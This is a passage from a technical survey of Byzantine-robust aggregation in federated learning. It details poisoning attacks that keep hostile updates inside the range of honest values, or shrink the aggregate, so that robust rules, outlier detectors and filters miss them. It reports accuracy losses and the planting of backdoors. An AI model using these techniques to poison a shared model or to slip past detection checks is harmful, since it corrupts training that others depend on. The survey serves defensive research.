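$$\kappa^* \;\le\; (\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f} \;\approx\; 5.8\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$$

for every $m$ up to $n-f$. A tighter bound applies when $m$ is large, because at most $f$ of the selected updates can be Byzantine. When few clients are Byzantine, this improvement starts once Multi-Krum averages about 17% of the updates. The table gives the ranges within which $\kappa^*$ must lie according to their formulas.

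| Clients (Byzantine) | Minimum for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1) | 0.01 | 0.98 to 5.9 | 0.04 to 1.3 |
| 100 (10) | 0.13 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 20 (4) | 0.33 | 1.3 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 4.4 |

Multi-Krum has the better upper bound in every row, which fits practitioners' preference for it. But the ranges overlap, so the result doesn't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum in the worst case. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose when there are few Byzantine clients. With none, Multi-Krum is the plain average and its true coefficient is 0, but the formula gives 1.

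These bounds also weaken the 2017 condition on the gradient. The average of the honest updates is an unbiased estimate of $g$, so Krum's expected output differs from $g$ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa^*}\sqrt d\,\sigma$. With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, the gradient must therefore be 2.8 times as long as the typical error instead of 9.5 times. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them Byzantine, the factor is still 2.8, while the original theorem requires 330. Blanchard and colleagues had asked whether their factor could be smaller. A 2023 analysis by Youssef Allouah and colleagues, with 6 in place of 5.8, was already enough to show that it could, at least for this version of Krum.

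The lower bounds come from specific examples. In the Krum example, 9 of 20 clients send 1 and the other 11, including 4 Byzantine clients, send 0. Krum outputs 0, although the honest average is 0.56, because it must output one of the submitted values. In the Multi-Krum example, 4 honest clients send −1, 12 honest clients send 0, and 4 Byzantine clients send a value just below 1. The honest values of −1 are slightly farther from the centre than the Byzantine values and so have slightly higher scores. Multi-Krum therefore discards them and keeps all four Byzantine values, which gives an output of almost 0.25 when the honest average is −0.25.

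## Poison that stays within the range of honest values

Multi-Krum fails in that last example because the four Byzantine values lie slightly closer to the centre than the four honest values it discards. An attacker can arrange something similar against every rule described so far. An inlier-mimicking attack places poison within the range of honest values, so that a rule that looks for outliers keeps it. The reasoning behind it is short:

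1. An aggregation rule receives only the clients' vectors, so it can judge a client only by where its vector lies.
2. Honest vectors differ, because each client computes its update from different data.
3. A Byzantine client can therefore send a vector that an honest client might also have sent, and no rule can tell the two apart.
4. If all the Byzantine clients choose vectors on the same side of the honest average, the aggregate moves to that side.

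The first premise no longer holds if the server uses other information, such as its own test data or a record of each client's past updates. The second would fail only if several clients repeated the same calculation, which would defeat the purpose of distributing the work.

### The smallest unavoidable bias

The comparison of two possible worlds, which earlier gave a minimum error of $0.14\sigma$, works for any distribution of honest values. Let the honest values in one coordinate have density $p$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, and let $\tau = \int \max(q-p,\,0)$ be the share of values by which the two densities differ. Suppose $\tau = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Byzantine share. In the first world, the Byzantine clients draw their values from the density $\max(q-p,0)/\tau$, and in the second from $\max(p-q,0)/\tau$. The server then receives the same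 mixture in both worlds:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,\frac{\max(q-p,0)}{\tau} \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\max(p,q) \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,\frac{\max(p-q,0)}{\tau}.$$

If the two honest means are $\delta$ apart, any estimate is at least $\delta/2$ away from one of them. Adding more clients doesn't help, because the mixture stays the same.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\tau$ is about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$, so the unavoidable error is about $1.25\,\varepsilon\sigma$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The hostile values in this construction are unremarkable because they lie on average about $1.25\sigma$ from the honest centre, and only about 1% of them are more than $3\sigma$ away.

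The unavoidable error is larger if the server knows only that the honest values have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. Suppose nine of ten clients send 0 and one sends $3.18\sigma$. Perhaps the distant value is Byzantine, and the honest mean is 0. But perhaps the distant value is honest and one of the zeros is Byzantine. The nine honest values then have a standard deviation of exactly $\sigma$ and a mean of $0.35\sigma$. Any answer is wrong by at least $0.18\sigma$ in one of the two cases. In general, this construction gives

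$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$. With 1% of clients Byzantine, the minimum error is about $0.05\sigma$, compared with $0.013\sigma$ for normally distributed values.

The same ten values also illustrate the smallest possible robustness coefficient. If the honest clients all send 0, their updates have no spread, so a rule with a finite coefficient must output 0. The rule therefore also outputs 0 in the other case, where its error is the full $0.35\sigma$. The squared error is one eighth of the variance, which matches the lower bound $f/(n-2f)$ listed by Bareilles and colleagues.

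These errors are small for a single parameter in a single round, but they can add up over millions of parameters and thousands of rounds. An attacker can cause errors at least this large even against the best possible rule, and real rules can allow much larger ones.

### The seven values again

In the running example, the honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and two Byzantine clients send 100. The table shows how far each rule's output is from the honest mean of 1.2 when the Byzantine clients send 1.4 instead.

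| Rule | Error when both send 100 | Error when both send 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28.2 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean around median, five kept | 0 | 0.14 |
| Multi-Krum, five averaged | 0 | 0.12 or 0.14 |
| Krum | 0 or 0.1 | 0.2 |

The median and trimmed mean do no worse than before, because two high values push the middle of the sorted list up by the same amount wherever they lie. The rules that discard distant values handled the crude attack well but do worse against the subtle one. Krum does worst because three clients now send 1.4, so each has two neighbours at distance zero and a score of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for 1.3 and 0.06 for 1.2.

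Three identical values might arouse suspicion, but the attacker can vary them slightly at almost no cost.

### An earlier version in centralized learning

Anomaly detectors had already struggled with poison that resembles normal data. Payl, for example, missed attacks whose byte frequencies were close to those of legitimate packets. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied the problem systematically for centrally trained classifiers. Their attacker adds hostile points equal to at most 3% of the training data. The defender then removes the 5% of points in each class that look most anomalous and trains on the rest.

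The five anomaly scores tested included distance from the centre of the class, distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour, and distance from a subspace fitted to the data. Existing attacks, which other researchers had designed without considering defences, failed against these. The new attacks used two ideas to evade all five.

The first is to concentrate the poison. A point far from all honest data still has close neighbours if the attacker puts several points beside it. A tight cluster can also turn the fitted subspace towards itself, much as chaff did to the traffic detector. Koh and colleagues cite ANTIDOTE for the subspace defence but use ordinary singular vectors, so they did not test ANTIDOTE's robust version. They also proved that concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. For a common family of two-class linear classifiers, an attacker who must stay within a fixed convex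 region can achieve any possible effect with only two distinct points, one for each class.

The second idea is a way to evade defences based on distance from the centre, which a small cluster can barely move. The attacker searches for the most damaging points that still lie within the defender's threshold. On a set of Enron emails, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, they raised the error of a classifier that labels opinions as positive or negative from 12% to 29%.

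The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is a strong assumption. But the result shows that removing more points than the attacker added does not guarantee removing the poisoned ones.

### A little is enough

The following year, *A Little Is Enough* applied the idea to distributed learning. Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg made small changes to all the parameters, always in the same direction. Designers of aggregation rules had assumed that an attacker must make large changes to at least some parameters.

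For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and every Byzantine client sends $\mu + z\sigma$. If all clients have similar data, the attacker can estimate both numbers from the updates that the Byzantine clients would have sent honestly. The attack is therefore more practical than ones that require seeing the honest clients' updates.

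The attacker chooses $z$ by counting how many honest clients it needs for a majority. With 24 Byzantine clients out of 50, a majority is 26, so two honest clients must have values above the Byzantine ones. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie below $\mu + 1.75\sigma$, which leaves 2 out of 50 above it, so $z = 1.75$. This $z$ is slightly too high, because only 26 of the 50 clients are honest and on average only one of those will lie above $\mu + 1.75\sigma$. The attack is only a little weaker as a result, since the median still falls near the largest honest values.

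In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, about 20% of 51 clients were Byzantine and used $z = 1$. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of test images correctly. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy and the approximate accuracy that remained. The second column shows how far the attack should move each parameter's aggregate, calculated by assuming that honest values are normally distributed, ten clients are Byzantine, and all ten get through Bulyan's first step.

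| Rule | Calculated shift | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | 20% |

(The trimmed mean here is the version inside Bulyan, which averages the $n-2f$ values nearest the median.)

A separate experiment supports this explanation. Baruch and colleagues shifted the parameters of every client and averaged the results. Accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of $0.5\sigma$ and to 20.9% with a shift of $1\sigma$. The second figure is almost the same as Krum's accuracy under attack, as expected if Krum selects a Byzantine update in nearly every round. As in the one-parameter attack on Krum, an update near the honest average can be closer to the other clients' updates than any honest update. Even when 5% of clients were Byzantine, accuracy with Krum fell by a third.

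Averaging did best because it keeps every honest value. If 10 of 51 clients are Byzantine and each shifts its value by $1\sigma$, the average moves by only $0.2\sigma$. The other rules discard honest values on the side opposite the Byzantine ones, which gives the Byzantine values more weight.

This doesn't make averaging safe, because a single client that sends a large enough vector can still ruin the model. Baruch and colleagues suggest a combined attack, in which one malicious client sends such a vector in case the server uses the average, and the others send small shifts in case it doesn't. The experiment shows that robust rules can reduce accuracy under attack as well as without one, and that testing them only against extreme values doesn't reveal this. The MNIST model was less fragile, since shifting every client's vector by $1.5\sigma$ lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 77.8%. Baruch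 and colleagues also used small shifts to plant backdoors.

### Small errors that reverse the direction of training

Most guarantees for aggregation rules limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient $g$. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that training also depends on direction. A small step reduces the model's error only if the aggregate points the right way, which on average requires

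$$\langle g,\ \mathbb E F\rangle \ge 0.$$

Late in training, when $g$ is short compared with the noise, an error well within the guaranteed distance can be longer than $g$ and reverse the step.

In their example with one parameter, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. The Byzantine values here are outliers, but two values of −0.1, which is within the honest range, would give the same median.

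They proved that this can happen to the median when there is one fewer Byzantine client than honest clients and every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, that limit is $0.29\sigma$.

The Byzantine clients attack Krum by all sending $-c\bar V$, a short vector pointing away from the honest average $\bar V$. With 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum adds up each update's distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. Each Byzantine update has ten exact copies among its neighbours, so at most two of its distances are greater than zero, while all 12 distances of an honest update usually are. Krum counts enough neighbours to reject identical updates that are far away, but it can still select identical updates that are close to the honest ones. The proof for Krum needs many clients when $c$ is small. For Byzantine updates half as long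 as the honest average, it requires at least 50 Byzantine clients and 53 honest ones.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues trained normally for 100 epochs and then introduced Byzantine clients, 12 out of 25 for the median and 11 out of 25 for Krum. Training broke down in both cases. These proportions are close to the most that either rule can tolerate in theory.

These results are consistent with the original theorem about Krum. Its definition of resilience already required a positive inner product, but the theorem guaranteed this only when the gradient is long compared with the noise. Xie and colleagues showed what an attacker can do when the gradient is too short for that guarantee to apply.

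### Searching for the most damaging update

The attacks so far use a formula, but Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the choice of updates as an optimization problem. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then tries to push the aggregate as far as possible in the opposite direction.

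To attack Krum, one Byzantine client moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the harmful direction, and the others send nearly identical vectors so that its update has close neighbors. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum would select the update. Against the median and trimmed mean, the Byzantine clients send values just beyond the largest or smallest honest one. More distant values would do the same damage but be easier to notice.

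The table shows test error in percent for a neural network trained on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine.

| Rule | No attack | Random values resembling honest ones | Optimized, attacker sees only its own clients | Optimized, attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 28 | 32 |

For the second column, Byzantine clients drew each parameter at random from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' real values. This did almost no harm, because random errors cancel out. Poison within the honest range does harm only when the Byzantine clients push consistently in one direction.

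Attackers also do much more damage by sending updates directly than by poisoning training data. Fang and colleagues ran an existing data-poisoning attack for ten days to produce 240 poisoned examples. In centralized learning, these examples raised a classifier's error from 10% to 16%. Spread over 20 of 100 clients, they raised it by only one or two points under each of the three robust rules. The optimized updates raised it by 6 to 66 points.

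Still, these attacks work best when the attacker knows the aggregation rule. An attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%, and one designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), improved on both earlier attacks. Their Byzantine clients send the honest average plus $\gamma$ times a harmful direction. The attacker tries several directions and searches for the best $\gamma$ for each aggregation rule. For an attacker who doesn't know the rule, they proposed two limits on $\gamma$ that define exactly when a whole vector stays within the honest range. Min-Max requires the hostile update to be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum requires its total squared distance to the honest updates to be no larger than the largest such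 total for an honest update.

The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, when the attacker could see the honest updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Designed for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
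| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The attack designed for Krum reduced accuracy to 9.9%, the level of random guessing. Hiding the honest updates from the attacker made little difference for Krum or the trimmed mean.

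The attacks did less damage under other conditions. The attack designed for the median lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy with the trimmed mean shrank from 45.8 to 14 points when the server picked ten of the 50 clients in each round, because some rounds then included few Byzantine clients. On a dataset of shopping records, the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* even raised Krum's accuracy by 16 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the shifts acted as regularization, the mild disturbance that engineers sometimes add to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

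### A defence that looks for a shared direction

If Byzantine clients must shift their updates in the same direction to do harm, the server can look for that shared shift. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own rule, divide-and-conquer, takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. The 2004 network traffic detector treated the directions of greatest variance as normal, but divide-and-conquer treats such a direction as suspicious because colluding clients create variance in the direction they shift their updates.

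On CIFAR-10, the new rule lost at most 6.3 points, even to an attack designed against it. It did much worse on handwriting from thousands of people, where honest updates point in many directions. There it lost 79 points to an attacker who could see the honest updates, but at most 12.7 to one who couldn't.

If honest and hostile updates each have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, this rule can reliably separate them when their means are at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ apart. Hostile updates closer than that may get through. Since they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all updates, they can shift the average by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma = \sqrt{6\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. This matches the lower bound's order of $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$, so no rule could improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions about the honest updates.

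### Attacks in 2026

Recent attacks need less information. In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) assume an attacker who knows that the server uses Krum but never sees an honest client's update. The attacker trains six clean models on its own data to estimate where honest updates will lie. It then trains a backdoored model and adjusts the resulting update to lie near the closest estimate.

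In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round, three of them Byzantine, this raised the number of rounds in which Krum selected a Byzantine update from 9 to 29 out of 100. Picking one of the ten updates at random would select a Byzantine one in about 30 rounds, so Krum had lost practically all its ability to exclude them.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) removed the need for collusion. They argue that coordinating hundreds of thousands of infected phones is impractical, so each of their Byzantine clients works alone, without knowing the aggregation rule. It computes an honest update and shifts it in the opposite direction. It limits the shift to the median round-to-round change in the shared model plus four times the median absolute deviation of those changes. ANTIDOTE used the same measure of spread to resist poison, but multiplied it by 1.4826.

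With 20% of clients Byzantine, the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by 12 points with the median, 15 with the trimmed mean and 12.5 with Multi-Krum. Min-Max, whose clients do collude, lowered it by 11, 14 and 9 points in the same tests. Mouri and colleagues found the attack from *A Little Is Enough* mostly ineffective against defences, since it lowered accuracy by only 7 to 8 points with these three rules. The original small shifts are thus no longer a demanding test, although poison that stays within the range of honest values can still do damage.

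### How much came from the work on detectors

Koh and colleagues built directly on the earlier research, citing Cretu and colleagues for the practice of cleaning training data and the ANTIDOTE paper for the subspace defence.

The papers on federated learning mostly did not build on the work on poisoned anomaly detectors. *A Little Is Enough* cites none of that work. It cites a 2017 paper by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang on data poisoning, but only as an example of defences that need access to the training data. Its attack starts from the assumptions of the papers on aggregation rules, so it was probably an independent rediscovery. Xie and colleagues discuss the median as a well-studied robust estimator, but their review of related work doesn't mention detectors either.

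Fang and colleagues adapted the spam-filter defence mentioned earlier. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead based their divide-and-conquer defence on newer methods from robust statistics and centralized learning, and they cite none of the detector papers. By 2026, the attack literature had become largely self-contained. Subramanian and colleagues cite only work on federated and distributed learning from 2017 or later.

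## How the number of parameters enlarges the error

When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine and honest values are normally distributed, the attacker can shift the median of one parameter's values by only about $0.14\sigma$. But the server takes a median for every parameter, and the attacker can shift them all at once. If $\mu$ is the mean of the honest updates, the total error is

$$\|F^{\text{med}}-\mu\| = \sqrt{d\,(0.14\,\sigma)^2} = 0.14\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

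For a model with 1,000,000 parameters, $\sqrt d$ is 1,000 and the error is $140\sigma$. In general, an error of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ in each parameter gives a total error of order $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$.

### Why no single value looks wrong

Suppose every Byzantine client sends $\mu + 0.2\sigma$ for each parameter. This is enough to shift every median by the full $0.14\sigma$, yet about 42% of honest values are higher. The update as a whole doesn't stand out either, because it is closer to $\mu$ than any honest update. With a million parameters, it is only $200\sigma$ from $\mu$, while random errors put an honest update about $1{,}000\sigma$ away.

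Only its direction distinguishes the Byzantine update from an honest one. An honest client's errors are positive for some parameters and negative for others, so they almost cancel out along the line from $\mu$ to the Byzantine update. Measured along that line, a typical honest update is about $\sigma$ from $\mu$, and the Byzantine updates are $200\sigma$ away. The server could easily detect this gap if it had the direction in advance.

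The geometric median has the same weakness. Each honest update is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre and pulls mostly sideways. If the estimate moves a distance $z$ towards a distant group of Byzantine updates, each honest update pulls it back with a strength of only about $z/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. The pulls balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{z}{\sigma\sqrt d} = \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma\sqrt d,$$

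which is $111\sigma$ in the example. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that discarding distant updates doesn't solve the problem either. The server cannot discard updates $1{,}000\sigma$ from the centre without losing the honest ones. If all the Byzantine clients place their updates at that distance in the same direction, they shift the average by $100\sigma$.

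### Tukey's median

Tukey's median, which statisticians had long known, avoids the factor $\sqrt d$. It is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that can be left on one side when a flat surface through the point cuts the space in two. In one dimension, Tukey's median is the ordinary median.

If honest updates are normally distributed and there are very many clients, any cut through $\mu$ leaves half of the honest updates on each side, so when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the depth of $\mu$ is at least 0.45. A cut through a point $t\sigma$ away from $\mu$, at right angles to the line joining them, leaves at most $0.9\,(1-\Phi(t)) + 0.1$ of the updates on the far side, even if every Byzantine update is there. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. This bound is below 0.45 once $t$ exceeds 0.28. Tukey's median is at least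 as deep as $\mu$, so it lies within $0.28\sigma$ of $\mu$ for any number of parameters.

Computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and checking a sufficiently fine grid of directions takes time exponential in $d$. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) note that the known approximations become much less accurate as the dimension grows, and that the minimum volume ellipsoid has the same problems. They quote Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that the estimators with high breakdown points seemed unusable even on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. For decades, statisticians had to choose between fast estimators whose error grew with the dimension and accurate ones they could not compute.

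### The filter

Two groups found ways around this dilemma in 2016. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't depend on the dimension $d$. Independently, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala found a method whose error grows only as $\sqrt{\log d}$, which is about 3.7 for a million parameters. It uses the average as its estimate in the half of the directions with the least variance, then repeats the process on the other half.

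Both methods rely on the fact that Byzantine updates can shift the average far only by adding a lot of variance. Suppose their mean is a distance $s$ from the honest mean. They then shift the average by $b = \varepsilon s$, and the variance they add along that direction is at least

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,s^2 = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,b^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the updates is poisoned and shifts the overall mean by $100\sigma$, it adds $90{,}000\sigma^2$ of variance in a direction where honest updates have a variance of $\sigma^2$. The server can find this direction without knowing it in advance by using PCA to compute the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

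The filter from the 2016 paper has several variants. A common one works like this:

1. Discard updates that are obviously too far away.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining updates.
3. Find the direction $v$ with the greatest variance.
4. If that variance is below a threshold, output the average.
5. Otherwise, compute each update's squared distance from the average along $v$. Remove each update with a probability proportional to this number, so that the most distant one always goes, and return to step 2.

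Some versions reduce an update's weight instead of removing it. The steps must repeat because Byzantine clients can divide themselves among several directions.

The filter also removes some honest updates. But when the variance along $v$ is well above the honest level, Byzantine updates account for most of the total squared distance, so on average the filter removes more of them than honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane use this to show that, with probability at least 2/3, the filter removes only a small share of the honest updates before it stops.

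Some Byzantine updates may remain, but they can no longer do much harm. If the threshold is $9\sigma^2$ and honest updates account for $0.9\sigma^2$ of the variance, then $b$ is at most $\sqrt{0.1 \times 8.1/0.9}\;\sigma \approx 0.95\sigma$. Byzantine updates that point in random directions can be impossible to tell from honest ones, but their effects largely cancel out.

The table compares the largest errors an attacker can cause when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the model has a million parameters, the updates are normally distributed, and there are far more clients than parameters.

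| Rule | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 140σ |
| Geometric median | 111σ |
| Average, without updates more than 1,000σ from the centre | 100σ |
| Filter with a threshold of 9σ² | roughly 1σ |
| Tukey's median | 0.28σ |

Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of finding outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning classifiers from maliciously corrupted examples, where a cruder removal step left an error that grew with the logarithm of the dimension. The divide-and-conquer defence of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr is a simplified filter of this kind.

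### What the filter assumes

The guarantee requires honest updates to have limited variance in every direction, and the server must know that limit roughly. So far $\sigma$ has been the standard deviation of a single parameter. If errors in different parameters are uncorrelated, it is also the standard deviation in every other direction. If the errors all rose and fell together, the standard deviation along their shared direction would be $\sigma\sqrt d$, which would bring back the factor of $\sqrt d$ that the filter was supposed to remove.

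The proofs also require the honest updates to be stable, meaning that removing any small share of them barely changes their average or their variance in any direction. If the only assumption is that the variance is bounded, stability requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the server would need about ten million clients. With that many updates, the error matches the earlier lower bound of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$.

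Diakonikolas and colleagues found that, even on ordinary datasets, a direct implementation of the 2016 filter removed no outliers in many realistic tests because its thresholds were too cautious. With tuned thresholds, it worked in hundreds of dimensions. One test used genetic data from Europeans. Plotted along its two main directions of variation, the data roughly reproduces a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples made the map unrecognisable, and the filter restored it.

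### Filters in federated learning

Lili Su and Jiaming Xu applied a filter of this kind to distributed training in 2018. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared filters with the older aggregation rules. When the server knows only that honest updates have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the error of the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can reach the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\,\sigma$. With a filter, the corresponding term is $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a million parameters, these expressions equal $316\sigma$ and $0.32\sigma$.

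But that is only one part of the error. The best rate that any method can achieve is of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac dn},$$

and Zhu and colleagues came within logarithmic factors of it for strongly convex error functions. The term $d/n$ is the ordinary error of averaging $n$ noisy updates. With 100 clients and a million parameters, it is 10,000, so even a server that removed every Byzantine update would be about $100\sigma$ from the true gradient in a single round. This ordinary error points in a new random direction each round, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every time.

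Having few clients also makes the attack harder to detect. A hundred honest updates in a million dimensions are nearly at right angles, and each is about $1{,}000\sigma$ from the centre. Along the direction of any one of them, the variance is about $1{,}000^2\sigma^2/100 = 10{,}000\sigma^2$, even when no client is hostile. To avoid discarding honest updates, the server must raise its variance threshold by a factor of about 10,000, which lets the attacker shift the average about 100 times further.

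The filters still did well in experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. They tested the filter and a related method, no-regret, which lowers the weights of suspicious updates more gradually. Both performed well under every attack tested, while every older rule in the comparison failed under at least one. The trimmed mean, for instance, failed under the attack that Fang, Cao and colleagues had designed for it.

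Zhu and colleagues made the computation manageable by cutting each layer of the model into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each block separately. The covariance matrix of a million parameters has $10^{12}$ entries, and the time needed to compute its eigenvectors exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) estimates that one processor core needs about 150 seconds for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, a small image classifier with 320,000 parameters would take about 57 days, and the filter may need to repeat the calculation many times in each round.

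### An attack on filtering in blocks

Splitting updates into blocks brings back some of the dependence on dimension. If an attacker can shift the average of one block by $b$ without crossing that block's threshold, then shifting all $c$ blocks produces a total error of $b\sqrt c$. With blocks of fixed size, $c$ is proportional to the dimension $d$, so the error again grows as $\sqrt d$.

Choudhary and colleagues based their HiDRA attack on this observation. In each block, the attacker computes the honest average and places all the Byzantine updates on the side nearer zero, close enough to the average to keep the variance just below the threshold. The filter therefore removes nothing, and the aggregate shrinks towards zero, so the model learns little. In their setup, with a fifth of the clients Byzantine, the formula gives a shift of about one honest standard deviation per block. Over the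 320 blocks of the MNIST model, these shifts combine to a Euclidean norm of about 18 standard deviations (√320). The bias they measured agreed almost exactly with their theory.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the filter lost under HiDRA with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and similar data on every client.

| Dataset | Attacker sees all updates | Attacker sees only its own clients |
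|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 (from 94% to 7%) | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 |

Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setup. The no-regret method lost as much accuracy as the filter on the first two datasets and was too slow to test on the third. HiDRA also worked with fewer Byzantine clients, lowering accuracy by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST with 5% and by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 with 10%.

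Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental. They proved that, for a certain family of inputs, a fast way to compute an aggregate whose error doesn't depend on the number of parameters would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. With $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, the best methods they cite for finding that direction take on the order of $d^3$ or $n^2d$ steps, whichever is smaller. PCA can work from the inner products of the updates, so with 100 clients and 320,000 parameters it takes about three billion steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The obstacle is therefore serious only when there are many clients as well as many parameters, and the blocks in these experiments were avoidable.

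But removing the blocks may not help much. The table shows how far an attacker could shift the average of a million parameters with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a threshold of nine times the honest variance. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, so the standard deviation in the widest direction is about $\sigma(1+\sqrt{d/n})$.

| Method | Far more clients than parameters | 100 clients |
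|---|---|---|
| Filter applied to whole updates | 0.95σ | 96σ |
| Filter applied to 1,000 blocks | 30σ | 125σ |

The blocks make the attack about 32 times worse when there are plenty of clients, but only 1.3 times worse with 100 clients, because the shortage of clients already causes most of the damage. Errors in real neural networks are correlated, so the figures for an actual model could be quite different.

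### Filtering without blocks or a fixed threshold

Two of HiDRA's three developers later helped to build a defence against it called RandEigen, introduced in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). Its first change to the filter is to replace each update's parameters with far fewer random combinations of them, about 1,400 for a model with a million parameters. This projection approximately preserves distances, so the server can look for the direction of greatest variance among the short vectors and then remove the corresponding full updates. The running time grows almost in proportion to $nd$.

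The other change is to the stopping rule. RandEigen has no preset threshold that an attacker could aim just below, and the server doesn't need clean data to choose one. It stops when the greatest variance barely changes from one step to the next, after $2\varepsilon n$ steps, or once it has removed a share $5\varepsilon$ of the updates. (With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, as in the main tests, this last limit has no effect.)

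The table shows accuracy in percent under HiDRA when a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. The third task was classifying the sentiment of sentences with BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters.

| Task | Average | Filter in blocks | RandEigen | RandEigen, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 | 94.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
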